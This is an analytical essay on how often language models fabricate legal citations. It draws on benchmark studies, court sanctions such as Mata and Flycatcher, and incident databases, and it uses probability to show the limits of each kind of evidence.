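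On citations and quotations, GPT-4 did worst on the Supreme Court, possibly because Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as non-errors. The first four rows come from prompts that included three worked examples. GPT-3.5's error rate on quotations from appeals decisions was 0% without the examples and 100% with them. It probably declined to answer without examples and invented quotations once it had sample answers to follow, since it is unlikely to have been able to quote obscure decisions perfectly. Dahl and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of prompt overall, but on this question, whether the model fabricated depended on the prompt.

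Supreme Court cases test the effect of prominence more cleanly because they all come from the same court. Dahl and colleagues ranked them by PageRank, a measure of how central a case is in the network of citations between cases. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate dropped sharply at around the 90th percentile. Errors were most common for the court's oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. When asked who wrote an opinion, the models named a few justices too often. Llama 2 tended to name Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

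Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the circuits that include California, New York and Pennsylvania, and generally worse on those in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential appeals court. A case's importance to lawyers therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model has retained it.

False premises caused further errors. When asked about a dissent that a Supreme Court justice had never written, GPT-4 accepted the premise 69% of the time and PaLM 2 accepted it 99% of the time. Llama 2 never did, but only because it rejected nearly every premise, including true ones.

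### The same problem in three cities

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to the same legal questions in three cities. The researchers took 100 questions about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic from an online legal advice forum, and removed any sign of where the person lived. They then set each question in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to name and summarise a relevant law. These were leading models in late 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

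Two lawyers compared the 900 summaries with the actual laws. They found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some were minor, such as citing the subsection next to the right one. Serious errors followed the same order, at 24%, 37% and 46%.

The Sydney results suggest that the size of the jurisdiction matters. The Fair Work Act applies throughout Australia, and 39% of the answers that cited it contained an error. The Residential Tenancies Act applies only in the state of New South Wales, and all 32 answers that cited it contained an error. On employment questions, the models did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Curran and colleagues suspect that the training text contains more about the laws of larger jurisdictions, but they could not check without access to it.

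The models often misdescribed laws, but only 0.5% of the answers named one that did not exist. The models nearly always cited statutes and regulations, and a few of these covered many of the problems. The answers for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws. The low rate of invented laws suggests that fabrication depends on the type of source even within law. The contrast with invented cases may be smaller than it appears, though, because versions of GPT-4o from the same year also fabricated few case citations when Liu and colleagues tested them.

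### Whether rarity makes the pattern general

However, the variation within law could be evidence for a general fault. If models make more errors about obscure cases and small jurisdictions because the training text rarely mentions them, the cause isn't specific to law, and the same problem should arise with rare diseases in medicine and small companies in finance. Kalai and Vempala's result about facts that appear only once in the training text predicts this pattern in any field.

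Naboulsi's results give this objection some support. With all three fields combined and no request for citations, 16% of answers about well-known work contained a fabrication, compared with 29% of answers about obscure work. When no real source existed, the rate was 55%. The effect of obscurity was not clearly larger in law than in science. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies of academic references that also support the objection. In one, more than 80% of references were fabricated when the prompts mentioned lower-income countries. In another, on economics, GPT-3.5 became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised.

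Rarity does not fully explain fabrication, however. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the fabrication rate was 45% for well-known work and 51% for obscure work, so asking for citations mattered more than obscurity. Differences between models can also matter more than rarity. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which fabricated far more than GPT-4o, mostly cited landmark cases, with a median citation count above 500. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105.

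The objection refutes the claim that law has a fault of its own. It does not justify applying an error rate from law to other work, because knowing that models do worse on rare facts does not tell users how far to trust an answer to their own question. In 2024, a Sydney worker asking about unfair dismissal and a Sydney tenant asking about a deposit could have used the same model on the same day and faced very different risks of error. Curran and colleagues warn that a test in one jurisdiction may not hold in another, and Artificial Analysis advises choosing models by field. A hospital would likewise need the error rate for the drugs its pharmacists ask about, measured with the kinds of prompts they write.

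## The case that court incidents show little about the model

Court rulings do not show how often a language model makes mistakes. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief has to decide whether the lawyer behaved properly, and can usually do that without knowing the software's error rate. Since *Mata v. Avianca*, judges have tended to blame the person who filed the work without checking it.

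A toy company called Flycatcher sued a group of sellers in the New York court that had decided *Mata*. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of the sellers, Affable Avenue, asked the court to dismiss the suit. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in his brief did not exist. Another seller's lawyer noticed and sent him a list. Feldman promised corrections, gave no date for them, and asked the other lawyer to check his new draft. When the judge ordered him to explain himself, he filed a response about the scribes of Ashurbanipal's ancient libraries. It attributed to *Mata* a sentence that came from an article about the case. While waiting for his hearing, he submitted a third document, which cited another nonexistent case.

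In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment against Affable because of how its lawyer, Feldman, had worked. She objected to his knowing use of flawed research methods, his refusal to verify what he filed and his unwillingness to come clean, and wrote that her objection was "not the use of AI per se". Feldman said he had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and he admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

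A few weeks later, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit took a similar view in an immigration case, *Dec v. Mullin* (FindLaw). Danuta Dec's lawyer had filed a brief containing two cases and a quotation that did not exist. The lawyer denied using AI, said she was "way too technologically challenged" to try, and supposed that she had copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges found her denial plausible, partly because the errors were few and mostly supported a point that nobody disputed. They admonished her publicly but imposed no other penalty. They wrote that, whatever AI's future in litigation, their concern was with trained lawyers who fail to check their citations. In June the same court fined another immigration lawyer $5,000 for two briefs full of fake quotations and citations from ChatGPT (Sawicki, 2026, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's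 Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*).

The court could decide *Dec* without settling whether a language model had been involved, so a ruling like that shows little about language models.

### What the duty to check implies about the model

One objection is that the need to check everything a model produces itself shows something about the model. A lawyer who adds up damages on a calculator does not redo the sum by hand, and no judge would fine her for skipping that check. She has to look up every case that a model cites, presumably because models invent cases.

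Failla's ruling gives the objection some support, because her judgment of the lawyer rests partly on a belief about the software. To punish Feldman she had to find bad faith, which American law allows a judge to infer when someone knows that something is highly probable and avoids confirming it. She concluded that Feldman knew his way of working with AI would, or very likely would, lead to bad citations.

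In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer had blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges searched those versions and found that they were not the source of the errors. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) wrote that the hallucination problem has "no end in sight" because it arises from how AI programs are trained and built, citing OpenAI's article on why models hallucinate. The article does trace the errors to training, but it also argues that models can avoid them by abstaining, so it supports her account of the cause better than her forecast.

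The objection is right that the fabrication rate cannot be negligible. It establishes much less about how high the rate is. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model fabricates citations independently of one another and that a brief contains 60 of them, as Feldman's did:

| Hypothetical fabrication rate per citation | Chance of at least one fabrication in the brief |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
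| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |

A careful lawyer would look up every case in the first two rows, and probably in the third, because she can't tell by eye which are fake, and citing a fake one can make her client lose the suit. So the duty to check can apply at error rates that differ a hundredfold.

The duty also predates language models. Federal rules have long required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they file, however they find their cases. The Fifth Circuit once proposed making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that existing rules already required accuracy.

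### What Charlotin's database records

Judges and journalists often use Damien Charlotin's database to gauge the scale of the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin started it in April 2025 because he found little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in law. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions.

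The database includes a case only if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark, and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He leaves out fake citations with no apparent link to AI, and uses of AI that caused no trouble.

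The count of court incidents has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them written that year. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites 2,203 court matters as of October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. On 23 November Robert gave the total as 2,334. Many of these matters involve misdescribed sources as well as invented ones. In 933 of Demir's 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

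Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November, although Elrod had said in February that the problem "is getting worse—not better". Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about the models, but the count would also fall if lawyers had begun to check their work or if judges had tired of writing about the problem. The latest figures may also rise as more decisions reach him.

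Nobody has a complete list of even the published decisions. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, while Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for suspect citations and Westlaw had flagged 797. A separate British collection, compiled by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

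Most entries also omit which model was used. At the end of May 2026, only six of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database named a tool, and none gave its version. Thirty-nine recorded only that the court implied the use of AI. Successive ChatGPT models have differed widely in how often they fabricate citations, so an incident with an unknown model cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### Who appears in the database

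Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used the database to find out which lawyers get caught. She downloaded the American entries in October 2025 and read the court orders in the 114 cases that involved lawyers' filings. Her paper, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, covers 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defence in 31%.

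Small firms are common in American law, so the 90% is less disproportionate than it looks. But lawyers at small firms may have no colleague free to reread a brief, and some work without the expensive legal databases. Schwartz had only limited access to federal cases when he turned to ChatGPT, and Feldman had no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, including one whom judges called out in four cases within 30 days. This repetition probably has more to do with the lawyers' habits than with any model.

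Only 34 of the 114 cases identified a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and Microsoft's Copilot in four. Pfefferkorn does not conclude from these counts that ChatGPT fabricates more often than Claude, and her data could not support that conclusion because they do not measure how much lawyers used each tool. If lawyers used ChatGPT four times as much as Claude, the same counts would make ChatGPT slightly more reliable.

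People without lawyers account for most of the cases. Pfefferkorn excluded 160 such American cases. UNC Law Library put their share at about 60% in June 2026, and Lee put it at 64% in Britain. People without lawyers are a much smaller share of those who go to court. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that they had long filed around 11% of cases and that they filed 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

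People without legal training are heavily over-represented in the database, though they often use the same mainstream chatbots as lawyers. This is probably the database's best evidence that incidents depend on the user. The comparison is rough, because the database also covers state courts, criminal cases and other countries, and because people without lawyers may use AI more. They also differ from lawyers in what they ask and in whether they can recognise a bad answer. Even so, anyone who treats the database as a measure of the models has to explain why the results vary so much with the user.

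### Why fabrications come to light in court

Invented sources are unusually likely to be caught in a lawsuit. The other side has a motive to look for mistakes and often the money to do it. A citation points to a specific page in a public record, so a few minutes' search will normally show whether the case exists. Checking is also getting easier. The *Dec* opinion notes that lawyers can submit whole briefs to Westlaw or Lexis for checking, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for the same purpose. Judges who find a fake often report it in a written decision that anyone can read.

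Few other fields have all of this. A bank analyst's memo may never leave the bank, and nobody is paid to look for errors in it. The nearest equivalent to a court record is probably the scientific literature, where references are public and easy to look up. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated because their titles appeared in none of four major databases. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no response from their publishers at the time of the audit. Some of the fabricated references had been public for years before the team searched for them.

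Even courts miss many fabricated cases. In *Dec*, the judges remarked that the government's lawyers had failed to notice the nonexistent cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons to expect an undercount. Many fabrications go unnoticed, judges do not mention many of those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where researchers could find them. By June 2026 the database held about 720 federal cases and only 340 from state courts. Much legal work also never reaches a judge, and when a letter of advice to a client cites an invented case, there is no opposing lawyer to look it up.

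Law's large share of the known incidents is therefore weak evidence that models are worse at law, or that they are reliable elsewhere. A field in which nobody checks their output will have few known incidents whatever the error rate.

### One count, two error rates

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities: how many filings people prepare with AI, the share of those that contain a fabrication, and the share of the fabrications that a court detects and records. The database supplies the product. Here are two hypothetical court systems that would look the same in it:

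| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share containing a fabrication | 10% | 0.2% |
| Filings containing a fabrication | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of those detected and recorded | 2% | 100% |
| Recorded incidents | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose two systems each have 2,000 incidents on record, but fabrications are fifty times as common in one as in the other. Only a separate measurement, such as a check of every citation in a random sample of filings, could reveal the difference.

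The two systems could be using the same model. Suppose it puts a fabrication into 20% of drafts. If the lawyers in System A catch half of these before filing, 10% of their filings will contain one. If the lawyers in System B catch 99%, the figure will be 0.2%. To estimate the model's fabrication rate from court incidents, a researcher would need to know how often lawyers catch fabrications before filing and how often courts notice the rest.

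Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose that in the following year lawyers in System A prepare three times as many filings with AI, but a better model halves the share that contain a fabrication. The database would gain 3,000 incidents instead of 2,000, and a newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had risen by half. Something similar may be happening in science. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis which found that new models rarely or never invent references. Topaz nevertheless warned that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

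None of the three quantities is well known for real courts. Surveys suggest heavy use. In one cited by Hicks, 96% of law firms' summer associates reported using AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But surveys of people don't show how many filings were drafted with AI. To estimate that, Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four American state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that the share with such signs in Santa Clara County, California, rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

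The Stanford researchers also found that such estimates can depend heavily on a detector's settings. One detector marked anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written. Legal writing is harder to classify because it has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases. The researchers therefore calibrated the detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where invented cases had revealed the use of AI, and counted the complaints that resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. The resulting estimate is meant to be conservative. It would tend to miss lawyers who use AI carefully and whose text doesn't resemble the filings with invented cases, but a fair error rate would have to include their work.

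### What a single incident can show

Most people hear of these errors one at a time. How far one incident should change someone's mind follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the rate is high) / P(evidence if the rate is low)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is fifty times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other multiplies the odds by fifty, while evidence that is equally probable under both leaves them unchanged.

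Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two hypothetical rates from the last table, 10% and 0.2% of filings, are equally likely, and then learns that at least one filing has contained a fabrication. If the filings are independent and every fabrication is discovered, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the rate and n is the number of filings.

| Filings | Probability of at least one fabrication at 10% | The same at 0.2% | Likelihood ratio | Her probability that the rate is 10% |
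|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 88% | 4% | 22 | 96% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The bottom row describes a newspaper reader's position. Millions of people use these models, so at either rate somebody was bound to file a fake case eventually, and a report that somebody did doesn't help her tell which rate is right. Even if courts noticed only 2% of fabrications, the lower rate would still produce about 40 known incidents in a million filings.

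Someone who reads a news report about a fabrication in a court filing learns only that at least one occurred. If she knew that a million filings had been thoroughly checked and only one contained a fabrication, she could practically rule out a rate of 10%. She can't do that from the report, because it covers the incident and not the filings in which nothing went wrong.

The top row shows when one incident is strong evidence. If she picks a single filing at random and finds an invented case in it, she has good reason to think the rate is high, because she knows the number of trials and chose the filing before she knew the result. Even if she had first given the higher rate only a 1% chance, she would now give it about 34%.

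In Feldman's brief, 14 of the 60 citations were fake, a rate of 23%. But the brief became famous because it was so bad, which means its error rate can't be used to estimate the usual one.

An incident is also informative when it should have been impossible. If a company claims that its tool can't cite a nonexistent case, one confirmed example refutes the claim, no matter how many correct answers the tool has given. Pfefferkorn notes that companies have sold legal research tools with such promises. Tools of this kind appear in her list, but an entry doesn't quite refute the promise, because some lawyers had used several tools and a lawyer's own account of where an error came from may be false. Feldman, for example, blamed automated citation checking for his fake cases, and Failla did not believe him.

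*Mata* was informative for anyone who thought, as Schwartz did, that ChatGPT was a search engine. A search engine can return the wrong case but does not write a new one. Anyone who had read the June 2023 ruling knew that a chatbot could invent a case, so they could not learn this from later incidents.

### How people generalise from an AI's mistake

Many people draw broad conclusions from single errors. *Algorithmic Transference*, a paper by Longoni, Cian and Kyung published shortly before ChatGPT appeared, reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. The studies concerned government decisions, such as who should get disability benefits, and some used real news articles. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, then judged whether a different algorithm or official would fail too. They generalized from the failure to another algorithm more readily than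 to another person.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to the way people tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as alike. Participants rated how far they belonged to the same group as the human or algorithm described to them, giving other humans an average of 5.3 out of 7 and algorithms 1.9. The researchers doubt that the algorithms were alike, because government agencies buy them from different contractors or build their own.

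*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments that also found people generalise more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. It explains this slightly differently, suggesting that people think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes, so they expect the error to recur.

The kind of error also affects how people judge a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. But participants who had to predict its results expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people, and a failure on an easy problem lowered their opinion of it more than a failure on a hard one. That would be a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who can't do fractions probably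 can't do algebra.

Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers parents' questions. They collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated equally useless, though one was a more understandable mistake than the other. For example, they imagine a parent who asks which car seat to buy. A reply about baby food is as unhelpful as a reply about where to install the seat, but it is also bizarre. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost 75% more trust than the others, and 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact very useful.

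A lawyer who invented an appeals court decision from memory, complete with judges and a docket number, would be dishonest or unwell, and nobody would trust her with anything else. Someone who judges ChatGPT as if it were a colleague will conclude from *Varghese* that it can't be trusted with anything else either, and the Dewey experiment suggests that many people do judge it that way.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants divided easy and hard problems between a human and an AI that did better only on the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box". They inferred from its good results on hard problems that it must be good at easy ones. A lawyer impressed by a fluent legal argument may trust its citations for much the same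 reason.

People do not generalise from a language model's performance in one subject to every other subject. Dreyfuss and Raux describe work by Vafa and colleagues in which people applied their conclusions about a model's mathematics to physics but not to literature. Whether people would generalise from law to medicine probably depends on how similar they think the two fields are.

These findings concern how people reason, and people who reason badly can still reach a true conclusion. Those who overreact to *Varghese* may be right that the model is unreliable elsewhere. But the experiments do explain why a widespread impression that AI can't be trusted adds little evidence beyond the incidents that produced it.

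### Copies, versions and rival models

A good reply to Longoni and colleagues is that the habit of treating all AI alike is roughly correct for copies of one model. Two benefits algorithms from different contractors may have nothing in common, but two lawyers who use the same release of ChatGPT are using the same model. A paralegal's misreading of a statute in Ohio is no reason to doubt a paralegal in Oregon, but a model that invents cases when a lawyer in Ohio presses it for more authorities will tend to do the same in Oregon. The answers may differ in detail, since the model's output is partly random and the lawyers may have different settings, but both copies have the same tendency.

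Even a long list of incidents is limited evidence about models' general reliability. Unlike a thousand errors by a thousand different lawyers, a thousand fabrications may come from a handful of models, in which case they are repeated observations of the same few systems. They can establish that those models fabricate in that kind of work, but after the first few dozen they add little about whether the fault extends any further.

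Successive versions of a model are less alike than copies, as the rises and falls in ChatGPT's citation errors have shown. Demir's paper offers some evidence on whether models from different companies fail on the same questions. It uses a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses, from a list, the holding for which the court cited a case. In about a third of the questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one, making "none of these" the right answer. On the example that the paper prints, six language models from five companies all picked the same wrong holding.

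Another of Demir's results is more systematic than a single example chosen for illustration. He paired Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six models, with a different sort of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when the second model agreed cut the wrong citations by half. In the other half, both models had chosen the same wrong holding. Unrelated errors would have coincided much less often.

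Shared errors strengthen the case that the fault is general across models, at least on questions where a wrong option closely resembles the right one. They also weaken the popular safeguard of checking one model's work with another. The Straits Times reports that a lawyer whose law clerk had found invented quotations in a draft asked Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. A different company's model might have caught some of them, but by Demir's figures a second model can miss as many errors as it catches. Checking the decisions themselves would have exposed every false quotation.

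## How often models fabricate in measured legal work

Unlike someone counting court incidents, a researcher who sets the questions and checks every answer knows how many chances a model had to fabricate. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, with early results released in 2024. The tools used retrieval, and their sellers made large promises for it. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

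*Hallucination-Free?* tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal queries. The researchers wrote the queries and registered them in advance, so that they could not later drop any that spoiled a result, and they read the answers themselves. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. By that definition, the Lexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4.

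The tools also failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI or Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, which gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the queries. Hallucinations made up well over half of Westlaw's failures, compared with less than a quarter of Ask Practical Law AI's.

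These rates measure bad responses, not how many of the cited cases were invented. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it. Magesh and colleagues would count that answer as a bad response, although a search for nonexistent cases would not flag it. Their figures also describe tools from 2024, built on the models of that time.

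### Invented cases in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues used a narrower measure, the share of case citations that lead to no case or to a case with a different name. To create their 92 prompts, they collected court documents containing AI fabrications and worked backwards to requests that could have produced those documents. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman be required to pay court fees, sets out her finances, and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

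The eight ChatGPT models produced over 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document if each model answered each prompt once. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The rise from 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

The prompts probably raise these rates because they copy requests that had led to trouble before and explicitly ask for citations, which Naboulsi found to increase fabrication. The narrow counting rule lowers the rates. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

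GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight models, is a year old. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family, which the study did not test.

### From citations to documents

A judge or client receives a whole document, so the chance that it contains at least one fabrication often matters more than the rate per citation. If each citation independently has a 1.23% chance of being fabricated, a document with 20 citations has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.9877²⁰) of containing at least one fabrication.

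| Fabrication rate per citation | 5 citations | 20 citations | 40 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 76% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 29% | 74% | 93% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o release) | 6% | 22% | 39% |

A model that fabricates a much smaller share of its citations can still produce as many documents with fakes if it cites more. In the table, a GPT-5.1 document with 20 citations is about as likely to contain a fake as a GPT-3.5 document with five. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document.

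The errors are probably not independent, though, because some requests are much harder than others. A prompt about a well-settled point may produce 20 real cases, while a prompt like Schwartz's, on a point with perhaps no authority behind it, may produce mostly fakes. A model also builds on what it has already written, so one invented case can lead to more. The invented text of *Varghese*, for example, cited several other fake cases.

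This kind of clustering lowers the share of documents affected without changing the rate per citation. At a rate of 1.23%, a document with 20 citations contains 0.246 fabrications on average. The share of documents with a fabrication could then range from 1.23%, if every affected document contained only fabricated citations, to 24.6%, if no document contained more than one. The 22% in the table is therefore close to the worst case. At 6.57%, the average is 1.3 fabrications per document, and if every affected document had exactly four, 33% of documents would be affected instead of 74%.

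Estimating a per-citation rate from a per-answer rate is just as uncertain. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, 53.7% of the legal answers contained a fabrication. If citations were fabricated independently, that corresponds to 32% per citation with two citations in each answer, and 14% with five.

### What researchers check the citations against

Researchers need a list of real cases to identify invented ones, and most lists have gaps. Liu and colleagues took 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeals briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, mostly decisions that lawyers cite by a Westlaw or Lexis number. Counting the missing cases as invented would have given a fabrication rate of about 10% per citation, higher than the rate for GPT-5.1, in briefs written before ChatGPT existed. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their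 own measurements by also searching Westlaw.

Automated checkers can make the same mistake. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from the old briefs and asked several models with search tools to find them. Of the 132 real citations in the test that CourtListener lacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 caught every nonexistent case they had planted, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error.

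Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how badly gaps in a reference database can distort a published hallucination rate. Four commercial models answered the same 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software extracted the articles of legal codes cited in their answers. It then checked each article against a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions and counted it as hallucinated if it was missing. The database held about 467,000 citation records in May 2026 and 331 million ten weeks later, when Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers again.

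| Model | Share of citations flagged, smaller database | Share flagged, larger database |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |

The answers were identical. Only the chance of finding a real article had changed. If a database holds a random share p of all citation records, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The smaller database had about 0.14% as many records as the larger one. At that share, an article with 1,000 citations has a 76% chance of appearing, and one with 100 citations has a 13% chance. Ovcharov used this formula to simulate the smaller database, with no information about the models' reliability, and the simulated scores were within about two percentage points of the original scores on average.

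A check against a separate register of statute texts showed that the larger database was more accurate. Ovcharov looked up 54 citations that the smaller database had flagged in answers from a fifth system, and all 54 articles existed. The larger database rejected only four articles cited by any of the systems. Two were certainly fabricated, including Article 1522 of a Civil Code that ends at Article 1308. The third was a real article that no decision in the database cites. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which parliament may have repealed.

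The original 15% to 21% was only coincidentally close to the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues reported. Their study covered another country, counted responses instead of citations, and used a wider definition of error. The similarity had helped make the original figure seem plausible, but agreement between two studies is weak evidence if either figure could be off by a factor of twenty or more.

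Apparent progress can be just as misleading. If a researcher tests a new model against the larger database and compares it with an older model's published score from the smaller one, the new model will look far better even if the two are equally reliable. Checking both against the same database removes that problem, but a sparse database still favours the model that sticks to often-cited law. With only 100 questions, Ovcharov found no statistically reliable difference between any two of the four models, whichever database supplied the scores.

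A weak check can also miss errors, as Dahl and colleagues' self-contradiction test did. Liu and colleagues took 300 of the answers about central holdings, favouring ones that had passed the test, and compared them with the decisions in Westlaw. The test had counted 115 of the 300 as free of hallucination, but the comparison confirmed only 42, which raised the sample's error rate from 62% to 86%.

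### Newer models, from memory and with search

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested much more recent models and checked their citations against a fuller list. NitiBench+ compares each statute section that a model cites with a collection of 106,041 sections of Thai law, including past versions. If the researchers cannot tell from the collection whether a section exists, they leave the citation out of the count instead of calling it fake. In November 2026 they published results for 33 models on 500 questions drawn from court decisions.

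When answering closed-book, the best models almost never invented a section. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen invented four of 4,489. Claude Fable 5.1's true rate may still be above zero, but if its citations were independent, a rate of 0.05% would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one fabrication.

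Other current models did far worse. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%. Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3 Nano Omni was the worst, at 53%. Because rates vary this much, a lawyer can learn almost nothing about the product she uses from a single fabrication rate for "AI".

A guessed citation is more likely to pass an existence check if it cites a statute rather than a case. In a code numbered from 1 to 1,308, nearly every number leads to a real article, so a model that guesses within that range will usually pass. A guessed volume and page of the *Federal Reporter* would also have to match the right case name. The Thai results fit this explanation. Of 19,815 invented citations across all the models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and only 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

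In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar* (2026), an annotator checked models' answers to a writing task from the Japanese bar exam and marked each mention of a law or precedent as hallucinated or not. The annotator marked 66.9% of the mentions of precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws. Those figures include real sources that a model misquoted, and the models were older ones such as OpenAI's o3. Still, such a wide gap is a reason not to assume that the near-zero Thai rates apply to American case law. Neither NitiBench+ nor Liu and colleagues measured how often the newest models invent cases.

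Search removed most of the remaining fabrication when models used it. With a tool for finding the law in force at the time of each case, all 13 commercial models on the NitiBench+ leaderboard and two openly available DeepSeek models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited. Four models never used the tool, and one of them, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, still invented 19.4% of the sections it cited.

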